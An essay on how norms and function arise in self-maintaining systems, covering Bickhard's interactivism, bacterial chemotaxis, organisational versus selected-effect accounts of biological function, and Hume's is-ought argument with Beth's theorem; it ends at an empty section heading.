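# How goals, norms and curiosity could arise in self-maintaining learning systems

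## Self-maintaining systems, norms and drives

A self-maintaining system is one whose activity helps maintain the conditions it needs to persist. Living things are the main examples, and a candle flame is about the simplest. Several philosophers and biologists hold that such systems bring something new into nature, because what they do can go well or badly depending on whether it keeps them going. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and theoretical psychologist at Lehigh University, has developed this idea further than most. His theory starts with success and failure in a bacterium and extends to goals, learning and emotion, then to curiosity and the wish to become good at things.

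### Two ways of lasting

Most processes, such as a rock falling, do not last, but some keep the same organisation over time. Bickhard's *Developmental Normativity and Normative Development* divides these processes by what happens when they are cut off from their surroundings.

An atom sits in an energy well, so it keeps its organisation until something supplies enough energy to change it. If isolated, it goes to thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which nothing further flows or changes of its own accord, and can remain the same atom over cosmological timescales. A flame or a cell is a far-from-equilibrium system, which lasts only while it exchanges matter or energy with its surroundings. If isolated, it also goes to equilibrium, but it stops being a flame or a cell.

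The system need not drive the exchange itself. Pumps and reservoirs can hold a vat of chemicals away from equilibrium for as long as someone runs them, and the chemicals contribute nothing to the pumping. A candle flame, by contrast, helps to sustain its own exchange. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, and vaporises it so that it can burn. The heat also creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases, and it keeps the temperature high enough for combustion. This is self-maintenance in Bickhard's sense, but when the wax runs low, the flame cannot detect the shortage or switch to another process.

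Unlike a candle, a bacterium can switch to another process when conditions change. In an example that Bickhard takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, a bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading towards higher concentrations of sugar. If it is heading towards lower ones, it stops, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. Swimming helps keep the bacterium alive in the first case but works against its survival in the second. By changing its activity as conditions change, the bacterium tends to remain self-maintaining, and Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance. *Book review*, the psychologist Lundh's (2025) assessment of Bickhard's latest book, quotes a passage that lists the requirements: a way of detecting orientation, however fallible, the means to swim and to tumble, and a link from the detecting to the doing. All of this has to stay in place as the bacterium switches between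 swimming and tumbling.

Howard Berg's tracking studies in the 1970s, summarised in *The type IV pilus steering committee*, showed that *Escherichia coli* swims in smooth runs interrupted at random by tumbles. Its flagella form a bundle that drives the cell forward when they turn counterclockwise. Clockwise rotation breaks up the bundle and changes the cell's orientation. According to *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, tumbles occur at a constant basal rate when there is no attractant, less often while its concentration is rising and more often while it is falling. The gradient therefore changes the probability of tumbling, whereas Bickhard's example suggests a switch between swimming and tumbling. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* explains that the cell does this by comparing the present concentration with a recent one. Once the concentration levels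 off, the tumbling rate gradually returns to its baseline because chemical changes to the receptors have made them less sensitive. The response therefore depends on differences in concentration rather than the absolute amount.

The example still holds, because a biased rate means that activity changes with conditions. But the mechanism tracks only whether a chemical is becoming more or less plentiful, not whether it will feed the cell. The cell therefore responds to saccharin, which does not feed it.

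### Norms, goals and drives

A norm is a standard by which something can go right or wrong. A key that will not turn in the lock it was meant for is a bad key, but there is no correct or incorrect way for a boulder to roll downhill. Under an instrumental norm, an action is right if it serves a given goal and wrong if it does not.

Instrumental norms concern how well something serves a goal, not whether the goal is worth having. A burglar who gets through a lock in ten seconds has met an instrumental norm. Bacteria that flourish in a wound do well by the standard of their own persistence even though they harm the patient, and nobody thinks they have a duty to stop. Writers in this field are therefore making no moral claim when they attribute norms to a cell. Bickhard hopes to extend his account to ethics eventually, but through many further steps that involve persons and societies.

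The simplest kind of goal is a set point, an internal condition that switches or steers activity until it is met, such as a thermostat's temperature setting. In animals, low blood sugar can trigger activity that ends in eating and restores the level. Bickhard adds that the hypothalamus, the brain region involved, may detect low blood sugar without representing it, so an animal can have this simple kind of goal without representing the goal.

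Bickhard thinks a theory of motivation should explain why an organism does one thing next rather than another, not what stirs it into action, which is what motivation usually means. A living thing that did nothing would die, so some activity is always under way. If motivation were what starts activity, a fed, warm and rested animal should stop until something else pushed it, and its play or exploration would need a special source of energy. Bickhard's theory needs no such source because the animal is already active, but it still has to explain why the animal would explore when it could pace up and down.

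A drive is an internal state that theorists propose as the cause of a type of behaviour, as hunger is supposed to cause eating. Curiosity, in its everyday sense, is a tendency to seek out what one does not yet know. Competence motivation is the tendency to seek mastery of one's surroundings for its own sake, as when a toddler repeatedly stacks blocks and knocks them over without expecting a reward. Both terms describe what people and animals do. Calling either one a *drive* adds a claim about the cause, which can be false even when the behaviour is obvious.

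### Two problems

It is unclear how facts about persistence could make anything a success or a failure. We can describe a candle completely in the language of physics and chemistry, without using the words "well" or "badly". When a draught lowers the temperature below the combustion threshold, the burning stops. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. This difficulty applies to flames and cells as much as to morals.

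Good and bad are asymmetric, since one is to be sought and the other avoided. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, points out that physics offers many differences but few asymmetric ones that could ground this. Bickhard's candidate comes from thermodynamics, where some stable things, such as a flame, need upkeep and others, such as an atom, do not. Whatever contributes to the upkeep is functional relative to the stability of the system, and whatever detracts from it is dysfunctional.

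A flame needs oxygen and will go out without it, but it is much less clear that anything will have gone wrong when it does. The candle raises this doubt more sharply than Bickhard's use of it suggests, because the burning that keeps the flame alight also uses up the wax. An observer could describe the flame with equal accuracy as a process that brings about its own extinction. If persistence is to count as success, something other than the observer's preference must make it so.

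The other problem is whether a theory can explain curiosity and competence without assuming them from the start. It is easy to account for exploration by positing a drive to explore, or to write a program that explores by including an information reward in its objective (a term that rewards novelty, surprise, learning or control). Both approaches assume the attraction to the unknown that the theory is meant to explain. Bickhard denies that motivations like curiosity are "distinct innate modules". He argues that they follow once an organism can learn and can respond to its own uncertainty, because it will then tend to choose activities whose uncertainties it expects to resolve.

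An explanation can fairly assume that many animals are able to learn, but not that they prefer what is learnable. If the account of learning or emotion already includes that preference, it reintroduces the drive under another name. Much therefore depends on what "tend" means in Bickhard's conclusion.

Whether a system can succeed or fail by its own standards is a separate question from whether curiosity needs its own drive. A reader could accept that a bacterium swimming the wrong way has failed at something and still think that curiosity needs its own drive. A modeller might also get exploration from an agent with no drive for novelty, yet hold that the agent succeeds or fails only by the modeller's standards.

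### From natural purposes to interactivism

Immanuel Kant gave the puzzle about purpose in nature its modern form in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He wrote that an organism is "both cause and effect of itself", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* describes his example of a tree. A tree keeps its species in existence by producing other trees, and it turns nourishment into its own kind of substance. It also grows leaves, which keep the trunk and roots alive. The parts of a watch also exist for the sake of the whole, but they don't make or maintain each other.

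Kant concluded that human beings have to think of organisms as purposes. He considered this principle regulative, meaning that it guides the investigation of nature without establishing that organisms actually are purposes. He also thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered. On this view, purpose comes from the way people have to judge organisms, so nothing in a bacterium itself grounds its norms.

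Physiologists approached self-maintenance through regulation. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, trace this idea from Claude Bernard, who held in the nineteenth century that all vital processes serve to keep the body's internal surroundings constant, to Walter Cannon, who recast that constancy as homeostasis in 1929. The idea then passed into cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Its founding paper grew out of an anti-aircraft predictor that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. Pickering reports in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

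Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a final condition, but a clock doesn't, even though it has a use. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which uses the remaining error to correct the course.

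This made goals respectable and explained how a mechanism could reach them. It did not explain why a miss should be a failure *for the torpedo*. The target matters to the navy that fired the torpedo, and the torpedo is destroyed if it succeeds. Another cybernetician, W. Ross Ashby, held the field to a stricter standard. Di Paolo's (2006) lecture on Ashby's work, *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes a method that treats the organism as a purposeless machine, so purposeful behaviour "must be explained rather than assumed". A theory of curiosity could be held to the same standard.

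Meanwhile, physicists and biologists were learning how order can arise and last in systems open to their surroundings. Ludwig von Bertalanffy worked on the steady states of open systems, and Ilya Prigogine on structures that exist only far from equilibrium. Rubin and colleagues stress that such order falls short of biological organisation. In the early 1970s, two biologists in Santiago, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, proposed that the missing element was self-production, which they named autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continuously regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unity. In a cell, for example, metabolism produces the membrane that holds it together. Later theorists generalised this circular dependence as closure of constraints, in which the structures that channel an organism's flows of matter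 and energy depend on one another.

Varela came to think that autopoiesis answered Kant. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combined it with the philosophy of Hans Jonas, who held that the central fact about an organism is its metabolism. An organism keeps its form only by continually exchanging its matter, so it is always at risk of perishing. Weber and Varela concluded that purpose is a real feature of organisms, not an observer's interpretation. In their example, sucrose has no significance as food until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. A chemist might accept that much, but they also rely on Jonas's view that only a living being can know life, and that people recognise striving in a bacterium because they know it in themselves. A sceptic who asked how norms arise from facts about persistence would see this as a second, disputable source of evidence, brought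 in where the argument from self-production is insufficient.

Bickhard's theory, interactivism, dates from the same years and began as a theory of knowledge. In 1973 he modelled a knower and its environment as two abstract machines, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. The knower's final state then depends on what the environment is like, so the interaction can serve to detect conditions in the environment or to bring them about. Bickhard dates to 1980 the idea that an indication of what the system could do next may be true or false, and so amounts to a representation. He dates his move to dynamic systems theory to 1983, made because abstract machines cannot capture timing, and his account of norms in far-from-equilibrium systems to 1993. He therefore added the thermodynamics twenty years into the project, as a foundation for an existing theory of knowledge. This helps to explain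 why he needs self-maintenance to ground truth and error as well as health.

In the preface to *The Whole Person*, Bickhard (2025) explains that his early positions were inconsistent with standard ones in psychology, linguistics and philosophy. Rather than give them up, he chose to replace related standard positions too, and his system grew. The book now covers topics from biological function through motivation, learning and emotion to language and ethics.

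Interactivism and autopoiesis still differ over what matters most in a living thing. Maturana and Varela focused on the closed circle of production within the system, while Bickhard focuses on exchanges across its boundary and how well the system manages them. Lundh also draws this contrast. A flame is not autopoietic because it builds no membrane, but Bickhard gives it the lowest level of autonomy, one below a bacterium.

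## Function: when a part of a self-maintaining system works or fails

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Physiologists call pumping its function and the noise a side effect. They say a heart is failing if it pumps weakly, but not merely because it thumps quietly.

Calling one of a part's effects its function helps explain why the part is there and sets a standard that the part can fail to meet. Animals have hearts, for example, because hearts pump. In *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, Artiga (2011) treats these as the two demands that every theory of function must meet. Artiga adds that a theory meant to replace the existing ones should also distinguish functions from lucky accidents and connect a part's function with what the part does now. Supporters of the organisational account think that appealing to self-maintenance can meet all four demands.

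### From requirements to a definition

Much of the later discussion goes back to a 2002 paper by Wayne Christensen and Bickhard. They began from the fact that a living thing's processes depend on one another. Muscles, for example, need oxygen at a certain rate, and the lungs can supply it only if blood keeps flowing past them. A part serves a function by meeting the requirements other processes place on it.

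Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary cell that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W
B → C + M
C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste and M is the molecule that forms the cell's membrane. A, B and C produce one another in a cycle. B has to yield M fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay, or the cell will fall apart. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell does not burst, but fast enough to keep the cycle going. Each part therefore has a right pace, set by what the other parts need.

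Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turned this idea into an explicit definition. A part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Contribution:** the part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
- **Production:** that organisation exerts constraints under which the part is produced and maintained.
- **Differentiation:** the system makes several distinct structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

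A constraint is something that channels a process or changes its pace without being transformed by it. The standard example is an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. But enzymes decay, so the cell has to keep making new ones, which requires other enzymes. Theorists use the term "closure of constraints" when each constraint in a set depends on at least one of the others and makes at least one other possible.

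The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and waste away, and helps keep temperature and acidity steady. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive. The body also makes lungs, kidneys and other organs that help maintain it in other ways. Oxygen is just as necessary as the heart, but the body does not make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but say it has no function.

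They also deny that the parts of a candle flame have functions. In 2009 they called the flame closed because it maintains itself, but all its ingredients converge on a single structure, the flame itself, which does all the maintaining. In *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) reserved the word "closure" for mutual dependence among several constraints. On this definition the flame lacks closure altogether, and they still deny that its parts have functions.

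On this account, a flame has no functions, even though it does several things that keep it burning, because it has no separate structures to which these jobs could belong. Mossio and colleagues show that a small change can be enough for functions to appear. A molecule that only catalyses the production of more copies of itself has no function, however complex it is. But if some of the copies begin to produce a different molecule, which forms a membrane and keeps the raw materials concentrated, the system has two kinds of component that help maintain it in different ways, and each has a function.

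The philosopher Michael Ruse raised the water cycle as a counterexample, since rain feeds the rivers and seas from which new rain comes. Mossio and colleagues answer that the cycle is not differentiated. Their answer is not very convincing, because clouds and rivers look at least as distinct as catalysts and membranes. A better answer uses the idea of a constraint. An enzyme guides a reaction without turning into its product, whereas water in a cloud turns into water in a river.

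According to Mossio and colleagues, a self-maintaining system must work in a certain way or cease to exist, and this requirement sets the norm for its parts. Someone could doubt that a condition for continued existence is a norm and still accept that the definition of function picks out the right effects.

### The selected-effect account

The main rival account defines a part's function by its history. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. For a single heart, this seems to mean that an effect brings about its own cause. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others avoided the problem by appealing to the heart's ancestors. Earlier hearts pumped blood, natural selection favoured the animals that had them, and this is why animals have hearts today. On this selected-effect account, a part's function is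 what its ancestors were selected for.

This account easily explains how a part can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping. The account also explains why holding up spectacles is not a function of the nose, since selection did not favour noses for doing so. But it makes the function of an animal's heart depend entirely on what other hearts did. Christensen and Bickhard called this epiphenomenalism, because we can learn nothing from the function about how the animal is organised now.

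The two accounts disagree about whether the parts of an organism with no history have functions. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact double of a living man. The double's heart has no ancestors, so on the selected-effect account it has no function and could not malfunction if it stopped. On the organisational account it seems to have a function immediately, because it keeps the body alive and the body keeps it alive.

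Strictly speaking, though, the definition requires the body to have produced the heart, and lightning produced this one. The body meets the condition only as it replaces the heart's materials, so even the organisational account depends on a little history, but far less than its rival does.

Artiga doubts that intuitions about such creatures are clear enough to settle much. A new mutation makes a better test. Suppose a mutation gives one bacterium an enzyme for digesting a sugar its relatives cannot use, and the bacterium comes to live on that sugar. On the organisational account, the enzyme already has a function in this first bacterium, while on the selected-effect account it has none until selection has acted on the bacterium's descendants.

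Barandiaran argues that selection favours such a trait because it already contributes something, so he suspects that the rival account is circular. Its defenders can reply, without contradiction, that the early contribution is a benefit that only later becomes a function. But they must then treat the enzyme's contribution to the first bacterium as a lucky effect, even if the bacterium would die without it.

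The accounts also disagree about whether a part that has stopped being useful still has a function. Mossio and colleagues say that it had one but no longer does, while on the selected-effect account it may still have one. Some selected-effect theorists reduce this disagreement by counting only recent selection.

### Can a part that contributes nothing malfunction?

Doctors would say that a malformed kidney that cannot filter blood is supposed to filter it and fails to. But by the definition, the kidney has no function because it contributes nothing to the body, and a part with no function cannot malfunction.

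Mossio and colleagues reply that a dysfunctional part is one that meets the conditions of production and differentiation but fails to contribute. The standard comes from the organism's class, whose members can maintain themselves in more than one way. Each way is a "regime of self-maintenance". Every human regime requires blood to be pumped around the body, but someone who goes blind can shift to another regime, finding new ways to get food and move about.

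This reply is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a part to contribute to the system in order to have a function. If the kidney instead has its function because the individual belongs to a class whose members have working kidneys, something must establish that membership. Common ancestry could establish it, as could a comparison with what is typical of the species, but the organisational account was meant to avoid relying on either.

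Saborido, Moreno and Mossio later looked for the standard within the individual. Barandiaran discusses the version of their solution in a 2015 book by Moreno and Mossio. It distinguishes the norms of the basic organisation, which keeps the body going in its present regime, from those of regulation, which shifts the body from one regime to another. On this account, a part malfunctions when it is adequate for the present regime but cannot adjust when the body shifts to another.

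One example is a coronary artery, which supplies blood to the heart muscle. When an animal meets danger, its nervous system shifts the body from rest to stress and the heart pumps faster. A stiff artery may not widen enough for the extra flow. It still has its function because it serves the body at rest, but it malfunctions because it cannot meet the demands of stress. On this account, a part either has a function or doesn't, but it can malfunction to different degrees.

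Barandiaran objects that this leaves out ordinary cases of malfunction. An artery may have narrowed so far that it slowly harms a resting patient, yet under this account it does not count as malfunctioning until a regulator signals it to change. The regulator also cannot malfunction unless a higher regulator controls it.

The bacterium *Synechococcus*, which Bich describes in *Biological Organization*, illustrates the second problem. It photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen at night, because the oxygen from photosynthesis is toxic to the nitrogen-fixing enzyme. An internal clock keeps the two activities apart. If the clock got stuck and oxygen poisoned the enzyme, most biologists would say the clock had malfunctioned. The two-level account would allow them to say this only if something else regulated the clock.

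Barandiaran proposes a single level of norms that come in degrees. The standard for a part is the smallest steady change that would keep the organism from heading irreversibly towards death. A model of the organism's viability can in principle specify this change. For example, an animal with large reserves can be slower to start eating than one close to starvation.

Barandiaran then distinguishes three ways a part can fail. Suppose a body is too cold. A mechanism that warms it fast enough is functioning, and one that warms it too slowly is subfunctional. One that cools it further is malfunctioning, and one that does nothing when it is needed is nonfunctional. Barandiaran's general definition of proper functioning requires only that a part's effects correlate positively with the needed change. The slow mechanism meets that requirement too, so the definition also has to specify how fast the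 change must happen.

This answers the original objection better. When a heart stops, the brain and kidneys still need blood for as long as they survive. Their need sets the standard for the heart's function, so that standard still applies after the heart has stopped.

Finding the part at fault can still be difficult. A starving cell may be absorbing food too slowly or swimming to the wrong places. Barandiaran suggests varying each activity, within the limits of its mechanism, to see which change would restore the cell. If the fault lies in absorption, an inhibitor may be blocking the channels that take in food. The search then has to continue back to the missing enzyme that should have neutralised the inhibitor.

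Compensation raises a harder problem. When one kidney fails, the other grows and filters more, so the blood may stay clean. Barandiaran replies that overwork gradually scars the healthy kidney, and that the body's blood vessels are still arranged for two kidneys. The eyes of someone who has been blind for decades and lives well are a less clear case. This person's present organisation may not require the eyes to work, unless leftover connections in the brain count as a need for sight. On the selected-effect account, the eyes are still failing, because they don't do what eyes were selected for.

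### Reproduction

A male produces sperm, but the sperm does not help keep him alive. It helps bring the offspring into existence, but the offspring did not produce it. Sperm therefore does not meet both the contribution condition and the production condition in either organism.

Craig Delancey concluded in 2006 that there are two kinds of function. Some parts, such as the heart, help to sustain themselves by sustaining the body. Others, such as sperm, help to produce more of the same part in another body of the same type. Christensen and Bickhard had counted lineages and species as self-maintaining systems too, so that sperm helps to maintain the species just as the heart helps to maintain the animal. Delancey objected that species have no clear boundaries or stable form, and that it is hard to see how their own organisation could give them an identity.

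Saborido and colleagues wanted to keep a single definition of function without relying on species. They start from the fact that self-maintenance takes time. The loop through the lungs closes within seconds, while the one through the stomach takes days. The body that benefits must therefore count as the same system as the one that later maintains the part, even though its materials change and it may grow or be injured. They argue that it is the same system because the earlier organisation causes the later one and a material connection links them.

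But this is also true of parent and offspring, since parts of the parents become parts of the child. Saborido and colleagues conclude that the two form one self-maintaining organisation on a longer timescale. Sperm helps to maintain this organisation and is produced by it, so it has a function under the definition. We can look at one organism or at the pair by "zooming" in or out.

Unlike a man and his younger self, a man and his son can exist at the same time, and either can die while the other lives. The comparison leaves out this important difference. Saborido and colleagues accept that parent and child are different individuals by other criteria, but hold that only the continuity of self-maintenance matters for function.

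Artiga and Martínez, whose criticism Holt (2020) cites in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argue that this solution makes the account historical after all. A particular quantity of donkey semen exists because earlier semen helped to produce the donkey that made it, not because it helped to produce itself. Its function therefore depends on what earlier semen did, as in the selected-effect account. Whether it ever fertilises an egg makes no difference to its function, so the complaint about epiphenomenalism applies to both accounts.

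They extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts have helped to keep the lineage going, and the lineage has kept producing hearts. If the function of semen depends on its role in the lineage, there seems to be no principled reason why the function of the heart should depend on its role in the individual.

Saborido and colleagues answer the point about predecessors by counting the semen of father and son as the same trait, at least when self-maintenance is the criterion of identity. The trait then helps to maintain itself, but what has the function is now spread over several animals, and few biologists would recognise it as a single part.

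Artiga and Martínez show that the organisational account's treatment of reproduction relies on history, but it does not follow that it relies on natural selection. In a population where every animal reproduced in the same way and no variant had ever competed, a parent and its offspring would still complete the loop. Their reproductive organs would therefore have functions on the organisational account, but not on a theory that requires selection among variants.

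### Cells that destroy themselves

In programmed cell death, or apoptosis, a cell dismantles itself in an orderly way. This process removes the tissue between an embryo's fingers, for example, and disposes of cells with damaged DNA. Holt reports one estimate that about 10 billion cells die this way every day in an adult human.

Holt focuses on caspase-3, an enzyme that helps carry out programmed cell death. It cuts a protein that normally blocks a DNA-destroying enzyme, and the freed enzyme then breaks up the cell's DNA. Biologists describe this as caspase-3's function, but it destroys the cell that made the caspase-3.

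Holt objects to the idea that caspase-3 serves the body instead, because a single enzyme in a single cell has too little effect to act as a constraint on a whole body. The enzyme is also lost when the cell dies, so helping the body does not help maintain the enzyme. Treating parent and offspring as one system does not solve this, because the enzyme itself still does not survive. Holt also asks why, if caspase-3 works for the body, the other parts of a cell should not do so too.

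Holt considers treating all the body's caspase-3 as one part and thinks that the same difficulty remains. That conclusion seems hasty, because the body keeps replacing the caspase-3 it loses, much as it replaces blood cells. The supply therefore outlasts the individual molecules, and as a whole it helps to keep the body alive. The drawback, as Holt points out, is that no single molecule would have a function of its own, although biologists regularly speak as if it did.

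Some single-celled algae also undergo apoptosis, although they have no larger body that could benefit. Holt reports that a dying cell can help neighbours of its own species and harm those of another strain. Researchers suspect that the process evolved because it helps the cell's relatives reproduce. This explanation fits the selected-effect account directly. Defenders of the organisational account would have to show that a loose group of related cells is a self-maintaining system, which raises Delancey's objection about species again.

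Holt recommends Delancey's distinction between sustaining a part and bringing about another of the same type. Caspase-3 can bring about more caspase-3 by removing a cell that would have become a fatal tumour, because the surviving body goes on to make more of the molecule. But in that case one molecule helps produce others, and no part contributes to its own maintenance. Holt accepts that functions of this kind need some basis other than a self-maintaining loop.

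### Too many functions?

Justin Garson argues that the organisational account is too liberal because it gives functions to parts that have none. Heart sounds are a good test case because they can help to maintain the heart that makes them. Doctors use the sounds to find disease, and a patient who is treated in time may live longer.

Mossio and colleagues accept that producing these sounds might be a function of the heart, but they call it secondary because it depends on a more complex regime that includes medicine. A part's primary function is the contribution it makes in the most basic regime that produces and maintains it. The heart's primary function is therefore pumping. Likewise, the nose's primary function is warming and moistening air, while holding up spectacles may be a secondary one. Even a rare and accidental contribution can qualify, because frequency does not matter. The account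 therefore ranks the doubtful functions below the familiar ones but still counts them as functions.

Barandiaran tries to keep accidental benefits from counting as functions by requiring that the organism's other parts depend on a trait's contribution. In the test case, a farmer unconsciously gives more food to brown-eyed rabbits because they remind her of an old girlfriend. A rabbit's gut needs food, but no part of the rabbit needs brown eyes, so attracting the farmer's favour is apparently not a function of brown eyes.

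The exclusion is harder to defend if the farmer is the rabbit's only source of food, because the gut then depends on eye colour through the farmer. The selected-effect account would not count this as a function in the first such rabbit, but it might after brown-eyed rabbits had outbred the others for several generations. In this case the accounts differ mainly over when the eyes acquire the function.

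## Whether conditions for persisting are norms

Organisational theorists say that a heart that stops has failed because the body then dies, so their standard for the heart depends on a standard for the body. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, makes this dependence explicit by placing the norm for each function under a global norm of continuing to exist. If nothing makes continued existence a norm, "the heart failed" means only that the heart stopped and the body then died.

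People who say that self-maintenance grounds norms may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that self-maintenance sets a non-arbitrary standard, one that no observer chose. A stronger claim is that falling short of this standard is bad for the system itself. The strongest is that the standard gives the system a reason to meet it. Suppose a bacterium is swimming away from sugar. On the weakest claim, swimming on is objectively worse at keeping the bacterium alive than turning round. On the stronger claim, swimming on is also bad for the bacterium, and on the strongest, the bacterium has a reason to turn round.

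### Hume's argument, step by step

Hume wrote that a move from "is" to "ought" seems "altogether inconceivable", but, as Bickhard points out, he gave little argument for this. Later philosophers supplied one. In the version that Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, sets out to refute, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A term can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it is already in the premises or a definition has introduced it.
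2. Every definition is an abbreviation built from terms already in use, as "bachelor" abbreviates "unmarried man".
3. We can therefore replace each defined term with the phrase it abbreviates, and keep going until only the terms of the premises are left.
4. The premises contain only factual terms.

So the conclusion, fully spelled out, also contains only factual terms. Bickhard notices that this argument would rule out much more than norms, because if conclusions can only rearrange what the premises contain, nothing new can ever emerge.

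In *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard criticises the assumption that acceptable premises state only observable facts, since it would also exclude the word "necessary". But he mainly objects to the idea that every definition is an abbreviation. In the late nineteenth century, David Hilbert gave axioms for geometry without stating what a point or a line is. The axioms describe how points and lines are related, for instance that exactly one line passes through any two points, and whatever satisfies all the axioms counts as points and lines. This kind of definition, called implicit definition, provides no phrase to replace "point", so the substitution that Hume's argument relies on cannot begin. Bickhard concludes that the argument is unsound.

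### Does Beth's theorem bring substitution back?

In the 1950s the logician Evert Beth proved a theorem that seems to undo this reply. Van Benthem (2026) states it in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* for theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", in which "all" and "some" range over objects but not over sets of objects. The theorem concerns a theory *T* with an old vocabulary *L* and one new predicate *P*. A model of *T* is an interpretation that makes the sentences of *T* true.

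- *T* defines *P* implicitly if any two models of *T* that have the same objects and interpret *L* in the same way also agree on what *P* applies to.
- *T* defines *P* explicitly if it implies ∀x(Px ↔ φ(x)), where the formula φ uses only the vocabulary *L*.

Beth's theorem is that *T* defines *P* implicitly if and only if it defines *P* explicitly.

Arithmetic on the real numbers gives an example. Suppose we know how to add and multiply but do not yet have the word "positive". We introduce it with axioms: zero is not positive, exactly one of *x* and −*x* is positive for every nonzero *x*, the product of two positive numbers is positive, and every positive number has a square root. Together these axioms imply that a number is positive exactly when it is the square of a nonzero number, although none of them has the form of a definition. We can now replace "positive" with "the square of a nonzero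 number" wherever it occurs.

Let *P* be "good for the system" and *L* the vocabulary of physics and chemistry. If the axioms and the physical facts together determine what is good for a system, then by Beth's theorem a formula in physical terms can replace "good for the system", and Hume's argument applies again. If they do not, two worlds could match in every physical fact and still differ in what is good for a bacterium. That would be a problem for Bickhard, who wants norms to emerge from thermodynamics.

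Van Benthem finds the same tension in the view that moral facts supervene on other facts, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Many philosophers like this view because it links moral facts to other facts without reducing one to the other. But supervenience looks very much like implicit definition, and in first-order logic anything that can be defined implicitly can also be defined explicitly. Van Benthem adds that someone would first have to turn the moral theory into a first-order one and defend that step.

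Bickhard knows the theorem and makes several replies. One is that the explicit definition need only apply to the same things as the original term, not have the same meaning. This is true, since "positive" and "square of a number other than zero" apply to the same real numbers but differ in meaning. Hume's argument, however, requires only a phrase that can replace the term in every proof, and the theorem guarantees that one exists.

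Bickhard's better reply is that the theorem does not hold for every combination of logic and models. It fails, for example, when only finite models count. Suppose the axioms for a finite queue state that the first place is not even and that exactly one of any two neighbouring places is even. These axioms settle which places are even, but no first-order formula that uses only "is ahead of" picks out the even places in queues of every finite length. In this case, as Bickhard says, an implicit definition can do something that an explicit one cannot.

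Avoiding reduction in this way depends on using a weak logic. In second-order logic, where we can also talk about sets of places, we can define a place as even if it belongs to some set that leaves out the first place and contains exactly one of every two neighbours. Van Benthem explains that second-order logic always allows this kind of routine definition, and suggests that such a "reduction" is harmless. Some non-classical logics also lack Beth's property, but he thinks anyone who adopts one needs a better reason than avoiding reduction.

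The queue also shows that a term can be new and impossible to eliminate without being normative, so Bickhard gains little from having such a term. We cannot eliminate "even" in first-order terms, yet being in an even place is just a fact about where someone is standing.

### What follows if Hume's argument fails

The first step of the argument is faulty in any case, as Arthur Prior showed in 1960. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought" that was not in the premise. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the logician Gillian Russell, explains that this is a cheat because the argument would still be valid if we replaced "be shot" with "be praised", or with anything else. Hume's defenders therefore restrict the principle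 to conclusions in which replacing what follows "ought" could make the argument invalid.

Charles Pigden accepts the restricted principle but thinks it is trivial. In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* (2010), he treats it as one case of the general rule that a valid inference's conclusion contains only what is already in its premises. Premises that never mention magnets yield no substantial conclusion about magnets either, and nobody infers from this that magnets lie outside nature. So Pigden thinks that we can't learn from the principle what moral concepts are, and that it does not refute naturalism. If he is right, Bickhard did not need to overcome the principle to defend a naturalistic account of norms.

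A naturalist needs a bridge principle, a truth that links factual terms to normative ones. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* notes that logic alone may be unable to take us from facts to a moral conclusion, but logic plus a bridge principle can, if the principle is true by virtue of what the words mean. G. E. Moore denied that there are any such principles for "good", but his denial is a claim about meaning that needs its own defence.

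Defining a normative term implicitly, through axioms, still requires a premise linking facts to norms, because the axioms are premises containing that term. A sceptic may agree to use "functional" as the axioms require and still deny that anything ought to be functional.

Bickhard's own definition of function is explicit. We can replace "serves a function" with "contributes to keeping the system far from equilibrium" wherever it occurs, which is the substitution that implicit definition was supposed to prevent. A naturalist can accept this, because if the definition is correct, the resulting sentence is both factual and normative, and Hume was wrong to assume that it could not be both. But implicit definition has no bearing on whether the definition is correct. Bickhard concedes that defeating Hume's argument shows only that nothing rules out a model of how norms emerge, and that someone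 still has to build one.

### Facts about what keeps a system going

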